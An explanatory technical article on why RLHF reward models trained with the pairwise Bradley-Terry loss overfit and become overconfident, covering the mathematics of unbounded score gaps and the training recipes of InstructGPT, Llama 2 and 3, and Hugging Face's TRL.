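# Overfitting in reward models: why they are trained without explicit regularisation, and what it costs

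## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which should reflect how much people prefer that answer to others. Developers use reward models to train language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A program can check whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, but it can't reliably check whether a summary is useful or an apology sounds sincere. People can judge these things, but they are slow and have to be paid, so the reward model learns from a limited number of their judgements, often tens of thousands, and then scores as many answers as training requires. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although in some versions another AI system supplies some or all of the judgements.

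Like any model fitted to limited data, a reward model can overfit, meaning it can get better at the comparisons in its training set without getting better at new ones. Methods for reducing overfitting are called regularisation, and many of them add a term to the training objective that constrains the model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that most reward models are trained with no regularisation beyond the standard loss.

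### One comparison

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early demonstration of RLHF on language models, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. One prompt was a post by a 20-year-old woman with two jobs who had forgotten to tell one boss about her hours at the other job, so she got no shifts that week, and who wanted to know how to make amends. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries wrote that she was scheduled "for the wrong week", which is false. A model that had gone through RLHF correctly wrote that she was not scheduled at all. In the evaluation, the first summary scored 3 out of 7 overall and the second scored 5.

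To collect training data, the researchers showed labellers a post with two summaries and had them pick the better one. Each choice becomes a record of the prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l (w and l for winner and loser). The record does not include the reason for the choice or how close it was. In a forerunner, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four answers, so that each reading of the prompt yielded more than one comparison.

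These labels can be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeller may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77%.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the pairwise loss

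A network that outputs scores can learn from choices only if some rule connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so one writes each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_w) then gives

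P(y_w beats y_l) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its input here is the score gap, Δ, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

The loss follows by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. If the N comparisons are independent, their joint probability is the product of the N values σ(Δ). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise. Averaged over the dataset, this is the pairwise loss:

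L = −(1/N) · Σ log σ(Δ), or equivalently L = (1/N) · Σ log(1 + e^−Δ).

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the accurate summary of the scheduling post a score of 1.5 and the inaccurate one 0.3. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks the accurate summary is σ(1.2) = 0.77, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the labeller had picked the other summary, the gap would be −1.2 and the loss 1.46. If the model gave both summaries the same score, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. A training step adjusts the weights to raise the preferred summary's score relative to the other's. The loss shrinks towards zero as the gap widens but never reaches it, so the formula sets no upper limit on the scores.

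*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, describes fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for pairwise preference data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the strong assumptions behind it, which are that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference between two scores matters, and that pairs are independent and unaffected by who labelled them. The same guide adds that real data often violates these assumptions. If one labeller prefers short summaries and another prefers thorough ones, no single score per summary describes both labellers' preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts a large literature showing that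 maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters, provided the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert treats the model as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

### The network that produces the score

Nearly every reward model of this kind starts life as a language model. Such a network converts each token into a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers that depends on that token and all the tokens before it. A language model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that matrix with a single weight vector v, the scalar head:

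r(x, y) = v · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The choice of the last token follows from the way these models read: only there does the hidden state have the whole prompt and the whole answer behind it. The network scores the two answers of a pair separately, and the scores meet only in the loss.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* built its reward models from a model already trained to imitate human summaries, adding a new head with random initial values. The first scores are therefore arbitrary functions of features that the language model had already learned, and training adjusts both the features and the head. Across seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about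 1.8%.

### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Adding the same constant c to every score does not change the gap, because (r_w + c) − (r_l + c) = r_w − r_l. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 for the two summaries give the same gap of 1.2, and so the same probability and loss, as scores of 1.5 and 0.3. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects.

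The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, and states that equivalent functions give identical preference probabilities. So if a summary of one post scores 4 and a summary of another scores 1.5, the first is not necessarily better. Developers set the zero point by convention after training. The summarisation project, for example, shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

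Doubling the scores from 1.5 and 0.3 to 3.0 and 0.6 doesn't change the ranking, but it widens the gap from 1.2 to 2.4, which raises the predicted probability from 0.77 to 0.92 and reduces the loss from 0.26 to 0.09.

### Two ways of using the scores

The model that the scores are meant to improve is the policy. The simpler method, best-of-n, leaves its weights untouched. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the top one:

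y_best = argmax r(x, y_i), for i = 1, …, n.

With the two summaries above and n = 2, the accurate one is selected. Lambert describes a similar method, rejection sampling, in which developers commonly generate 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt and then fine-tune the policy on the selected ones.

Selection shifts the distribution of answers away from what the policy would ordinarily write, and researchers measure the shift by KL divergence: the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. For best-of-n the standard formula is

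KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used it as the exact value. Later work is more careful, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same expression as an upper bound. It is easy to see why it cannot always be exact: a policy that writes the same answer every time stays where it is however many copies one draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator that takes into account how probable the selected answer was to begin with.

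Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the complete text, and an algorithm, classically one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, the policy could drift a long way from ordinary text, so developers subtract a KL penalty. The quantity to maximise, on average over prompts and the policy's own answers, is

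R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model it started from, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from that model. If the accurate summary scores 1.5, the policy is three times as likely as the reference model to write it, and β is 0.5, then the penalty is 0.5 × log 3 = 0.55, leaving a reward of 0.95. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model was trained.

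The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* uses to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A constant added to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels, so the shift that was harmless in the loss is harmless here too. The scale of the scores does not cancel. With β = 0.5, the gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds of the accurate summary over the inaccurate one by e^2.4, about 11. Double the scores and the factor becomes about 120, exactly as if someone had halved β. Best-of-n has no such sensitivity, because rescaling by a positive number never changes which answer comes first.

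### Overfitting, overconfidence and over-optimisation

A reward model overfits when it learns patterns in its training comparisons that don't hold in new ones. Suppose the winning summaries in a small dataset happen to contain the words "screwed up" more often than the rejected ones. The model can lower its training loss by giving a higher score to any summary with that phrase. Its accuracy might then rise to 90% on the training pairs but stay at 68% on new pairs, where the phrase doesn't predict which summary wins.

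A reward model is overconfident when its predicted probabilities are higher than the rate at which labellers agree with it, and this can happen even if it ranks answers well. When the gap between two answers' scores is about 5, the model predicts that labellers will agree with its ranking 99.3% of the time. If they agree on only 80% of such pairs, the model is overconfident, and a well-calibrated model would have given a gap of about 1.4. Disagreement between people limits how much confidence is justified. If two people drawn from the same pool agree on 73% of comparisons, as the summarisation researchers did, then even an ideal predictor can match one person's choices at most about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73). An average prediction of 99% on such data is therefore too high.

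Over-optimisation happens later, when a policy trains on the scores or selects by them, and the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation and worse after heavy optimisation, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. A caption in that paper uses "overfits" for this process, a usage that still causes confusion. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, which appears as a difference in performance between two sets of data on the same task, from over-optimisation, where the score is the wrong target but the policy does get better at earning it.

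The distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation is sound, but the two are causally linked, and Lambert himself lists overfitting of the reward model as a possible source of over-optimisation. Finding no sign of overfitting on held-out comparisons would not rule this out, because those comparisons usually come from the same sources as the training data, and a policy under optimisation soon writes answers that resemble neither.

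### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation is a term or rule added to training to constrain the model. The KL penalty is an example, but it constrains the policy, usually after the reward model has finished training. For the reward model, explicit regularisation could be a penalty in the loss for large scores, or a rule that changes labels from "certainly better" to "probably better".

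Implicit regularisation is restraint that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. A small learning rate keeps the weights near their starting values, and a pretrained starting point supplies features that a few thousand comparisons could not have produced. The most common measure, according to Lambert, is to stop after one epoch, a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. Two reward models with the same pairwise loss can therefore differ a good deal in how strongly they were regularised if one was trained for one epoch and the other for ten.

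## What the pairwise loss does when nothing bounds it

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each training step widens a score gap, and whether the widening ever stops. For a single comparison the loss is log(1 + e^−Δ), and differentiating it with respect to the gap gives

dL/dΔ = −e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ) = −1 / (1 + e^Δ) = −σ(−Δ).

This gradient is negative at every gap, and its size, σ(−Δ), is the probability that the model gives to the answer the labeller rejected. The size is therefore close to 1 for a pair the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for a pair it ranks correctly with near certainty.

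| Score gap Δ | Predicted probability of the preferred answer | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | −0.982 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0181 | −0.0180 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 | −0.00034 |

The gradient at a gap of 8 is about 800 times smaller than at a gap of 1, but it is not zero. Suppose training could adjust the gap directly, with a learning rate of 0.1. Going from 1 to 4 would take about 550 steps, going from 4 to 8 about 29,000, and going from 8 to 12 about 1.6 million. Each extra unit takes roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the one before it, so the gap grows like the logarithm of the number of steps and has no upper limit.

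### Data that a model can rank perfectly

If a model ranks the preferred answer first in every training pair, doubling its scores always lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of scores minimises the total. Statisticians call such data separable. If the model ranked one pair the wrong way round, doubling would make that pair's negative score gap more negative and raise its loss. If the gap went from −4 to −8, the pair would add about 4 to the total loss, which is more than the combined reduction from 200 correctly ranked pairs whose gaps go from 4 to 8.

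Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where training goes when there is no finite optimum. They studied logistic regression, and a reward model fits their setting exactly if developers freeze the network and train only the scalar head. The gap is then v · (h_w − h_l), a weight vector multiplied by the difference between two hidden states. After t steps of gradient descent, the theorem says,

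v(t) = v̂ · log t + a remainder,

where v̂ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1, and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of v settles while its length, or norm, keeps growing. The final direction is the one that a support vector machine would find, because the narrowest gaps come to dominate training: a pair with a gap of 4 pushes about 54 times as hard as a pair with a gap of 8.

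The direction of the weights settles far more slowly than the loss falls. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance to the final direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving that distance can take a million steps instead of a thousand. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the few images it still got wrong added more to the loss as the scores grew.

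They conclude from this that developers should use the error rate on validation data, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. This advice suits a reward model less well than a classifier that only has to pick a label, because the size of a reward model's scores affects how far reinforcement learning moves the policy.

The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent. In an experiment by the same researchers, Adam, the kind of optimiser that developers normally use for language models, settled on a different direction. For deep networks, the proof holds only under special conditions, such as training only one layer. The doubling argument doesn't depend on the optimiser or on these conditions. Any network with a scalar head can double its scores by doubling v, so once it ranks every training pair correctly, no finite weights minimise the loss.

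### A pair on which people disagree

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73.1% of the time, which is the rate that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to a gap of 1. The expected loss on a new judgement of this pair is

0.731 · log(1 + e^−Δ) + 0.269 · log(1 + e^Δ) = log(1 + e^−Δ) + 0.269 · Δ.

The expected loss is 0.58 at a gap of 1, 1.09 at a gap of 4 and 2.15 at a gap of 8. Giving both answers the same score has an expected loss of 0.69, so by this measure a gap above about 2.2 is worse than no gap, even if it is in the right direction.

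Accuracy is the same in all these cases except the tie. A model that scores A higher matches 73.1% of new judgements whether its gap is 1, 4 or 8, so a developer who looks only at accuracy cannot tell a calibrated model from a very overconfident one.

The slope of the expected loss is σ(Δ) − 0.731, which is zero at a gap of 1. Training on many judgements of the same pair would therefore stop close to the right gap without a penalty. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the best gap is log(73/27), or 0.99, because widening it further adds more loss on the 27 votes than it removes on the 73. With a single vote, widening the gap always reduces the loss, so the best gap is infinite. Preference data for language models usually has a single vote per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that developers typically compare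 each answer with one other answer, once.

How much the excess matters depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any rescaling that preserves the order still identifies the best one. This is true for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a gap four times too wide acts like a β four times too small.

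### One rare comparison among a thousand

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute reward overfitting to comparisons that appear too rarely in the dataset. Their example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one of options 1 and 3. Each option has its own score, which training can set to any value.

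Option 1 wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with option 2, and the fitted gap between their scores is close to the true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. The score of option 3 appears in only one term of the loss, the one for its single comparison with option 1, so the other thousand comparisons cannot keep it finite. If option 1 wins that single comparison, which has probability 0.73, the fitted score of option 3 falls to minus infinity. If option 3 wins, which has probability 0.27, its fitted score rises to plus infinity, and a policy that maximises the fitted score will choose option 3, whose true reward is 0, over option 1, whose true reward is 1.

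This dataset isn't separable, since options 1 and 2 each win some of their comparisons, but one of its gaps is still infinite. The exact condition for a finite fit goes back to the mathematicians Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957). Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state that however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, where it must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. Option 3 has only one comparison, so it has either no arrow leading in or no arrow leading out, and the condition fails whether it wins or loses.

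An added penalty can make the fit finite. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) penalise predicted preferences for moving away from a prior belief, and prove that the best prediction then lies strictly between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior and a penalty weight of 1, their formula gives a probability of 2/3, equivalent to a gap of 0.69. They present this as a guarantee against over-optimisation, which claims too much, because a wrong comparison in the three-option example would still put option 3 above option 1, by 0.69 instead of infinity.

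### Theorem 2.2 and the consistency of maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem (Theorem 2.2). For any number of samples n above 500, there is a three-option problem, with true rewards 1, 0 and 0, in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards' expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than C, however large C is.

In the proof, each sample compares options 1 and 2 with probability 1 − 1/n, and options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n. The chance that option 3 appears exactly once in n samples is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36. Option 3 wins that one comparison with probability at least 0.26, so the chance that it appears exactly once and wins is more than 0.09.

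That figure counts only the cases in which option 3 wins. If option 1 wins, the ranking is right but the fitted gap is still infinite, and since option 3 would win 27% of future comparisons, the expected loss is infinite too. The theorem therefore understates how often the loss is infinite in its own example. But it proves only that one bad problem exists for each n, so it doesn't show how common such problems are. The researchers add that with more than three options the probability can approach 1.

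Theorem 2.2 is compatible with the standard consistency result, Theorem 2.1 in the same paper, because the two make different assumptions about how often each kind of comparison occurs. Under Theorem 2.1, each kind occurs at a fixed rate, and the rewards fitted by maximum likelihood converge to the true ones as the number of samples goes to infinity. If 1 sample in 500 involves option 3, then 50,000 samples contain about 100 such comparisons. Option 3 wins about 27 of them, so its fitted score is finite and roughly right. The chance that option 1 wins all 100 is around 2 in 10^14. In Theorem 2.2 the rate is 1/n, which falls as the data grow, so option 3 still appears only about once in 50,000 samples.

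A finite fit becomes likely quite quickly as each pair is compared more times. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, a 2026 paper, derives a lower bound on the probability of a finite fit, and the bound tends to 1 as the number of comparisons per pair increases. For three options with true rewards 1, 0 and 0, the bound is 98.8% when each pair is compared 20 times.

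Preference datasets rarely grow in that way. When developers pay for more labels, they usually buy comparisons of new answers to new prompts, so the total goes up while the number of comparisons per answer stays at about one. If every answer had its own free score, consistency would offer no reassurance, because the fitted score gap would be infinite for every pair in which each answer had won or lost its only comparison, and that would be every pair in the dataset.

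### How a neural network differs

Rankings of whole chatbots come much closer to the classical setting. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, where each model took part in over 26,000 on average, so a separate score per model works well. A reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, which it can do only because it computes scores from features that many answers share. If the score is a linear function of fixed features, the problem becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. One strange label for option 3 then has little effect, as long as option 3's features also occur in thousands of other comparisons.

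A single label on one pair can't disagree with itself, but labels on different pairs can disagree when the pairs share features. Suppose 100 pairs each have one accurate answer and one inaccurate answer, each pair is labelled once, and labellers pick the accurate answer 73 times. If accuracy is the only feature, all 100 comparisons share one weight, and the reward gap that minimises the loss is 0.99, the same as if 100 people had judged a single pair.

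If the model also has one extra feature for each comparison that occurs nowhere else, it can memorise all 100 labels, including the 27 that went against accuracy, and the data become separable. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the shared weight then grows like 0.46 · log t. A new pair has none of the extra features, so its prediction depends only on the shared weight. The shared feature, accuracy, does predict labellers' choices, but its growing weight makes the model overconfident. The predicted probability that labellers choose the accurate answer slowly approaches 100%, although they still choose it 73% of the time.

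Real reward models have this kind of capacity. Even the smallest in the summarisation project had over 2,000 times as many parameters as training comparisons. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version, a linear model with random features, noisy labels and at least as many effective parameters as training examples. Because of the noise, no model could predict every new label, but with so many parameters the training data are still separable. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Accuracy can suffer too. For one class of problems, any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best achievable error rate, whereas a model stopped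 in time needs only polynomially many. Accuracy did keep improving in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but image labels contain far less disagreement than human preferences do.

Stopping training at the right moment removes the problem in this setting, and the model is then calibrated in the limit of large samples. Training without a penalty also gives a model fairly close to one trained with an explicit penalty on squared weights. At any point in training, if the penalty strength is matched to the number of steps, the ratio of the lengths of the two weight vectors is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. But the stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which are unknown.

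The push on a real network also varies from pair to pair for reasons unrelated to error. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, followed the gradient from the gap back into the weights. For the scalar head, the size of the update is

σ(−Δ) · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the hidden states of the two answers. An update of this kind widens the pair's own gap in proportion to the distance squared, so if two pairs have the same error and one is four times as far apart, its gap widens 16 times as fast. On the benchmark RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found the shortest distances and the weakest updates among reasoning problems, where a correct solution and a flawed one may be almost identical on the page. A refusal and a compliant reply to a harmful request are much further apart. Long training can therefore produce very large gaps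 on pairs that merely look different while it is still correcting subtle ones. A gap can also widen because the hidden states themselves grow, a route that becomes important when developers try to penalise the scores.

Reward models also differ from the three-option example in how long they train. Zhu and colleagues show that after a single gradient step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose option 3 has won its one comparison. Option 1 then has 731 wins and 270 losses, a difference of +461, while the difference is +1 for option 3 and −462 for option 2. Option 1 ranks first despite the wrong label, because one comparison can move a score only a limited amount in one step. The scores are still poor estimates, since they put option 3 well above option 2 when the two are equally good, but they grow without bound only if training continues.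 This is part of the case for stopping after one epoch.

The same researchers checked whether networks with shared features still overfit. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to relabel comparisons from a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants according to Bradley-Terry probabilities. The data therefore met the assumption behind the loss, so a violation of that assumption could not explain any failure. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs of training with the ordinary pairwise loss. The test loss kept falling with iterative data smoothing, the paper's proposed remedy, which replaces the hard labels with softer ones as training proceeds.

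## Why the standard recipe has no penalty term

Developers of commercial models saw the same overfitting after an epoch or two. They responded by limiting how long the reward model trains and by working on its data. Apart from one short-lived addition, they did not change the pairwise loss.

### The recipes of InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3

The standard recipe follows OpenAI's InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes their reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and was trained on answers to 33,000 prompts. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked labellers to rank four to nine answers per prompt instead of choosing between two. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

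At first the researchers shuffled all these comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each of nine ranked answers appears in eight comparisons, so one pass could train the network on the same text eight times. The researchers solved this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses, so that each answer contributed to only one update per pass. Validation accuracy and validation loss both improved a lot, and training took less compute because the network processed each answer only once per pass. Lambert points out that averaging also stops prompts with many ranked answers from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

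OpenAI trained the model for one epoch. According to the paper's appendix, changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly overfitted the model, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". This doesn't show whether the ranking also got worse, because a model's loss on new data can rise while its accuracy improves, as happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

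Meta's researchers report in *Llama 2* (2023) that they also trained for one epoch, because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. They did change the loss, though. Labellers graded each preference on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the researchers subtracted a margin m from the score gap, with a larger m for a stronger preference:

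L = −log σ(Δ − m).

Lambert lists this margin among regularisation methods, but it widens the gaps between scores. If 73.1% of people prefer the same answer in a pair, and the margin is 1 whichever answer a labeller picks, the gap that minimises the expected loss rises from 1 to about 1.65. The finished model scores new answers without subtracting a margin, so a gap of 1.65 amounts to a prediction that 84% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

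Meta found that the margin improved the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose answers differed clearly. It also found that the margin made the model worse on pairs of similar answers (quoted in Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026, *What do Reward Models Memorize?*).

Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefits diminished as the team scaled up the data. The team still filtered out pairs with similar answers, as it had for Llama 2. For some prompts, annotators also edited the preferred answer to improve it, which produced a clear ranking of three answers.

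The results for Llama 2 suggest why filtering helps. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of the pairs they had graded "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those graded "negligibly better / unsure". If labels in the lowest group are nearly random, a network can reduce its training loss on them only by memorising them. Leaving such pairs out removes much of this noise, but also gives the network less training on fine distinctions.

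### What the software does by default

Developers outside the large companies often start from an open-source library such as Hugging Face's TRL. As of August 2026, TRL's reward trainer applies no penalty by default, according to its documentation page, *Reward Modeling*. An optional term that keeps scores centred on zero is off, although the page recommends a coefficient of 0.01 for it. TRL also sets weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to 0 and disables dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

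By default, however, TRL trains for three epochs, doesn't test the model on held-out comparisons during training, and doesn't restore the best checkpoint at the end. So anyone who keeps the defaults leaves out the penalty, as OpenAI and Meta did, but also gives up the short training they relied on. The default learning rate is 0.0001, twice the value in the April 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* and at least ten times the rates that OpenAI and Meta used.

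Other recipes fall in between. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) trains a reward model for two epochs with a small weight decay. EasyDeL, a smaller library, enables the centring term by default in its reward config, with a coefficient of 0.1, ten times the value Hugging Face recommends.

| Reward model | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1 | 0.000009 | 64 prompts | none reported |
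| Llama 2 | 1 | 0.000005 (70 billion parameters), 0.00001 (smaller models) | 512 pairs | margin |
| Mistral-7B, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* | 2 | 0.000002 | 512 | weight decay of 0.01 |
| TRL defaults | 3 | 0.0001 | 8 pairs per processor | none |

Optimiser settings can also include weight decay. Meta used the same settings for its reward models as for the Llama 2 base models, so any weight decay in those settings applied to the reward models too.

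Weights can move much further under TRL's defaults than under Meta's recipe, and the extra epochs account for only a small part of the difference. With 100,000 comparisons, Meta's one epoch in batches of 512 takes 195 steps, while TRL's three epochs in batches of 8 take 37,500 steps on a single processor. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run is a rough ceiling on how far a weight can travel. That ceiling is about 0.001 for the smaller Llama 2 reward models and about 1.9 for TRL's defaults. Training on eight processors would lower TRL's ceiling to about 0.23, because larger batches mean fewer steps.

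### What restrains the model instead

Lambert states that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss. That is fair for explicit terms, but training also has implicit restraints, the most important being that it makes only one pass over the data. During the first epoch every comparison is new to the model, so its error on each one is an error on unseen data. On average, the updates therefore reduce the expected loss on new comparisons, and wherever people disagree, that loss is minimised by a finite difference in reward.

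In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the 27 labels that went against accuracy therefore keep the gap at about 0.99 while the pairs are new. From the second epoch on, the network can start to memorise those labels, and the gap grows again.

Verhoeven and colleagues saw this change from one epoch to the next when they trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on two datasets of people's own conversations with chatbots, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000 pairs). On PRISM, the training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, which they interpret as a sign that the models had memorised the data. Validation loss and accuracy were both best after one epoch, so here the ranking got worse along with the loss. After three epochs, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY.

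The decline after two extra epochs occurred even though the researchers had added a centring term and trained only adapters, small sets of new weights that amounted to about 2% of all parameters. Earlier work they review found that adapters memorise less than full fine-tuning at the same level of performance.

To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 models on different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models but not of the other five. The difference between the two groups' average predictions for a pair measures how much a correct prediction depends on training on that pair. Memorisation was strongest on pairs where users had a clear preference, and the researchers suggest that the models reduced their loss by widening the score gap between responses they already ranked correctly. The pattern appeared both on PRISM,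 where the loss included a margin that rewards wide gaps on such pairs, and on COMMUNITY, where it had no margin.

The other restraints, such as the pretrained starting point and a low learning rate, are weaker. OpenAI and Meta also reduced the learning rate to 10% of its peak by the end of training, so that late comparisons moved the weights less than early ones. Gradient clipping, which TRL applies by default, limits the size of the gradient from any one batch, so a few strange labels can't dominate a step. All these measures slow the growth of the scores, but none sets a maximum, so their effect weakens as training continues.

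### The case for leaving a penalty out

None of the three developers explains why the recipe has no penalty on the scores, but their explanations of other choices suggest several reasons, some better supported than others.

The best-documented reason is that reward models are trained for only one epoch, so each comparison is used once and there is much less memorisation for a penalty to prevent. A penalty would also shrink the score gaps on clear-cut pairs, along with those that come from memorisation.

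This reason fails when there is too little data for one pass to be enough. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used 2,835 training examples, so one pass in batches of 24 would have taken about 118 steps. Its preference-based reward model was trained for 30 epochs, and the version with the best accuracy on a development set was kept. This is a form of early stopping, but it doesn't guard against overconfidence, because accuracy stays the same if the gap between the two responses' scores doubles in every pair.

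The single-pass rule also does little for rare kinds of prompt. If a kind of prompt occurs only once and its label is wrong, the model learns from the wrong label even without repetition. Model size may also be a factor. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes overfitting as common when developers train large reward models.

Another possible reason is that only the differences between scores matter, so developers can shift all the scores after training. OpenAI did this to make answers written by labellers average zero. Developers therefore don't need to penalise the model for a high average score. But this doesn't justify ignoring the size of the differences, which affects both the loss and the policy.

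Meta dealt with the overall size of the scores after training the reward model, by whitening them before reinforcement learning. Whitening normally means shifting and rescaling scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Meta did this to make training more stable and to balance the scores against the KL penalty. Whitening cancels inflation that affects all scores equally, but it can't correct individual pairs. If a typical gap is 1 and a memorised gap is 8, dividing the scores by 2 gives gaps of 0.5 and 4, so the memorised gap is still eight times as large.

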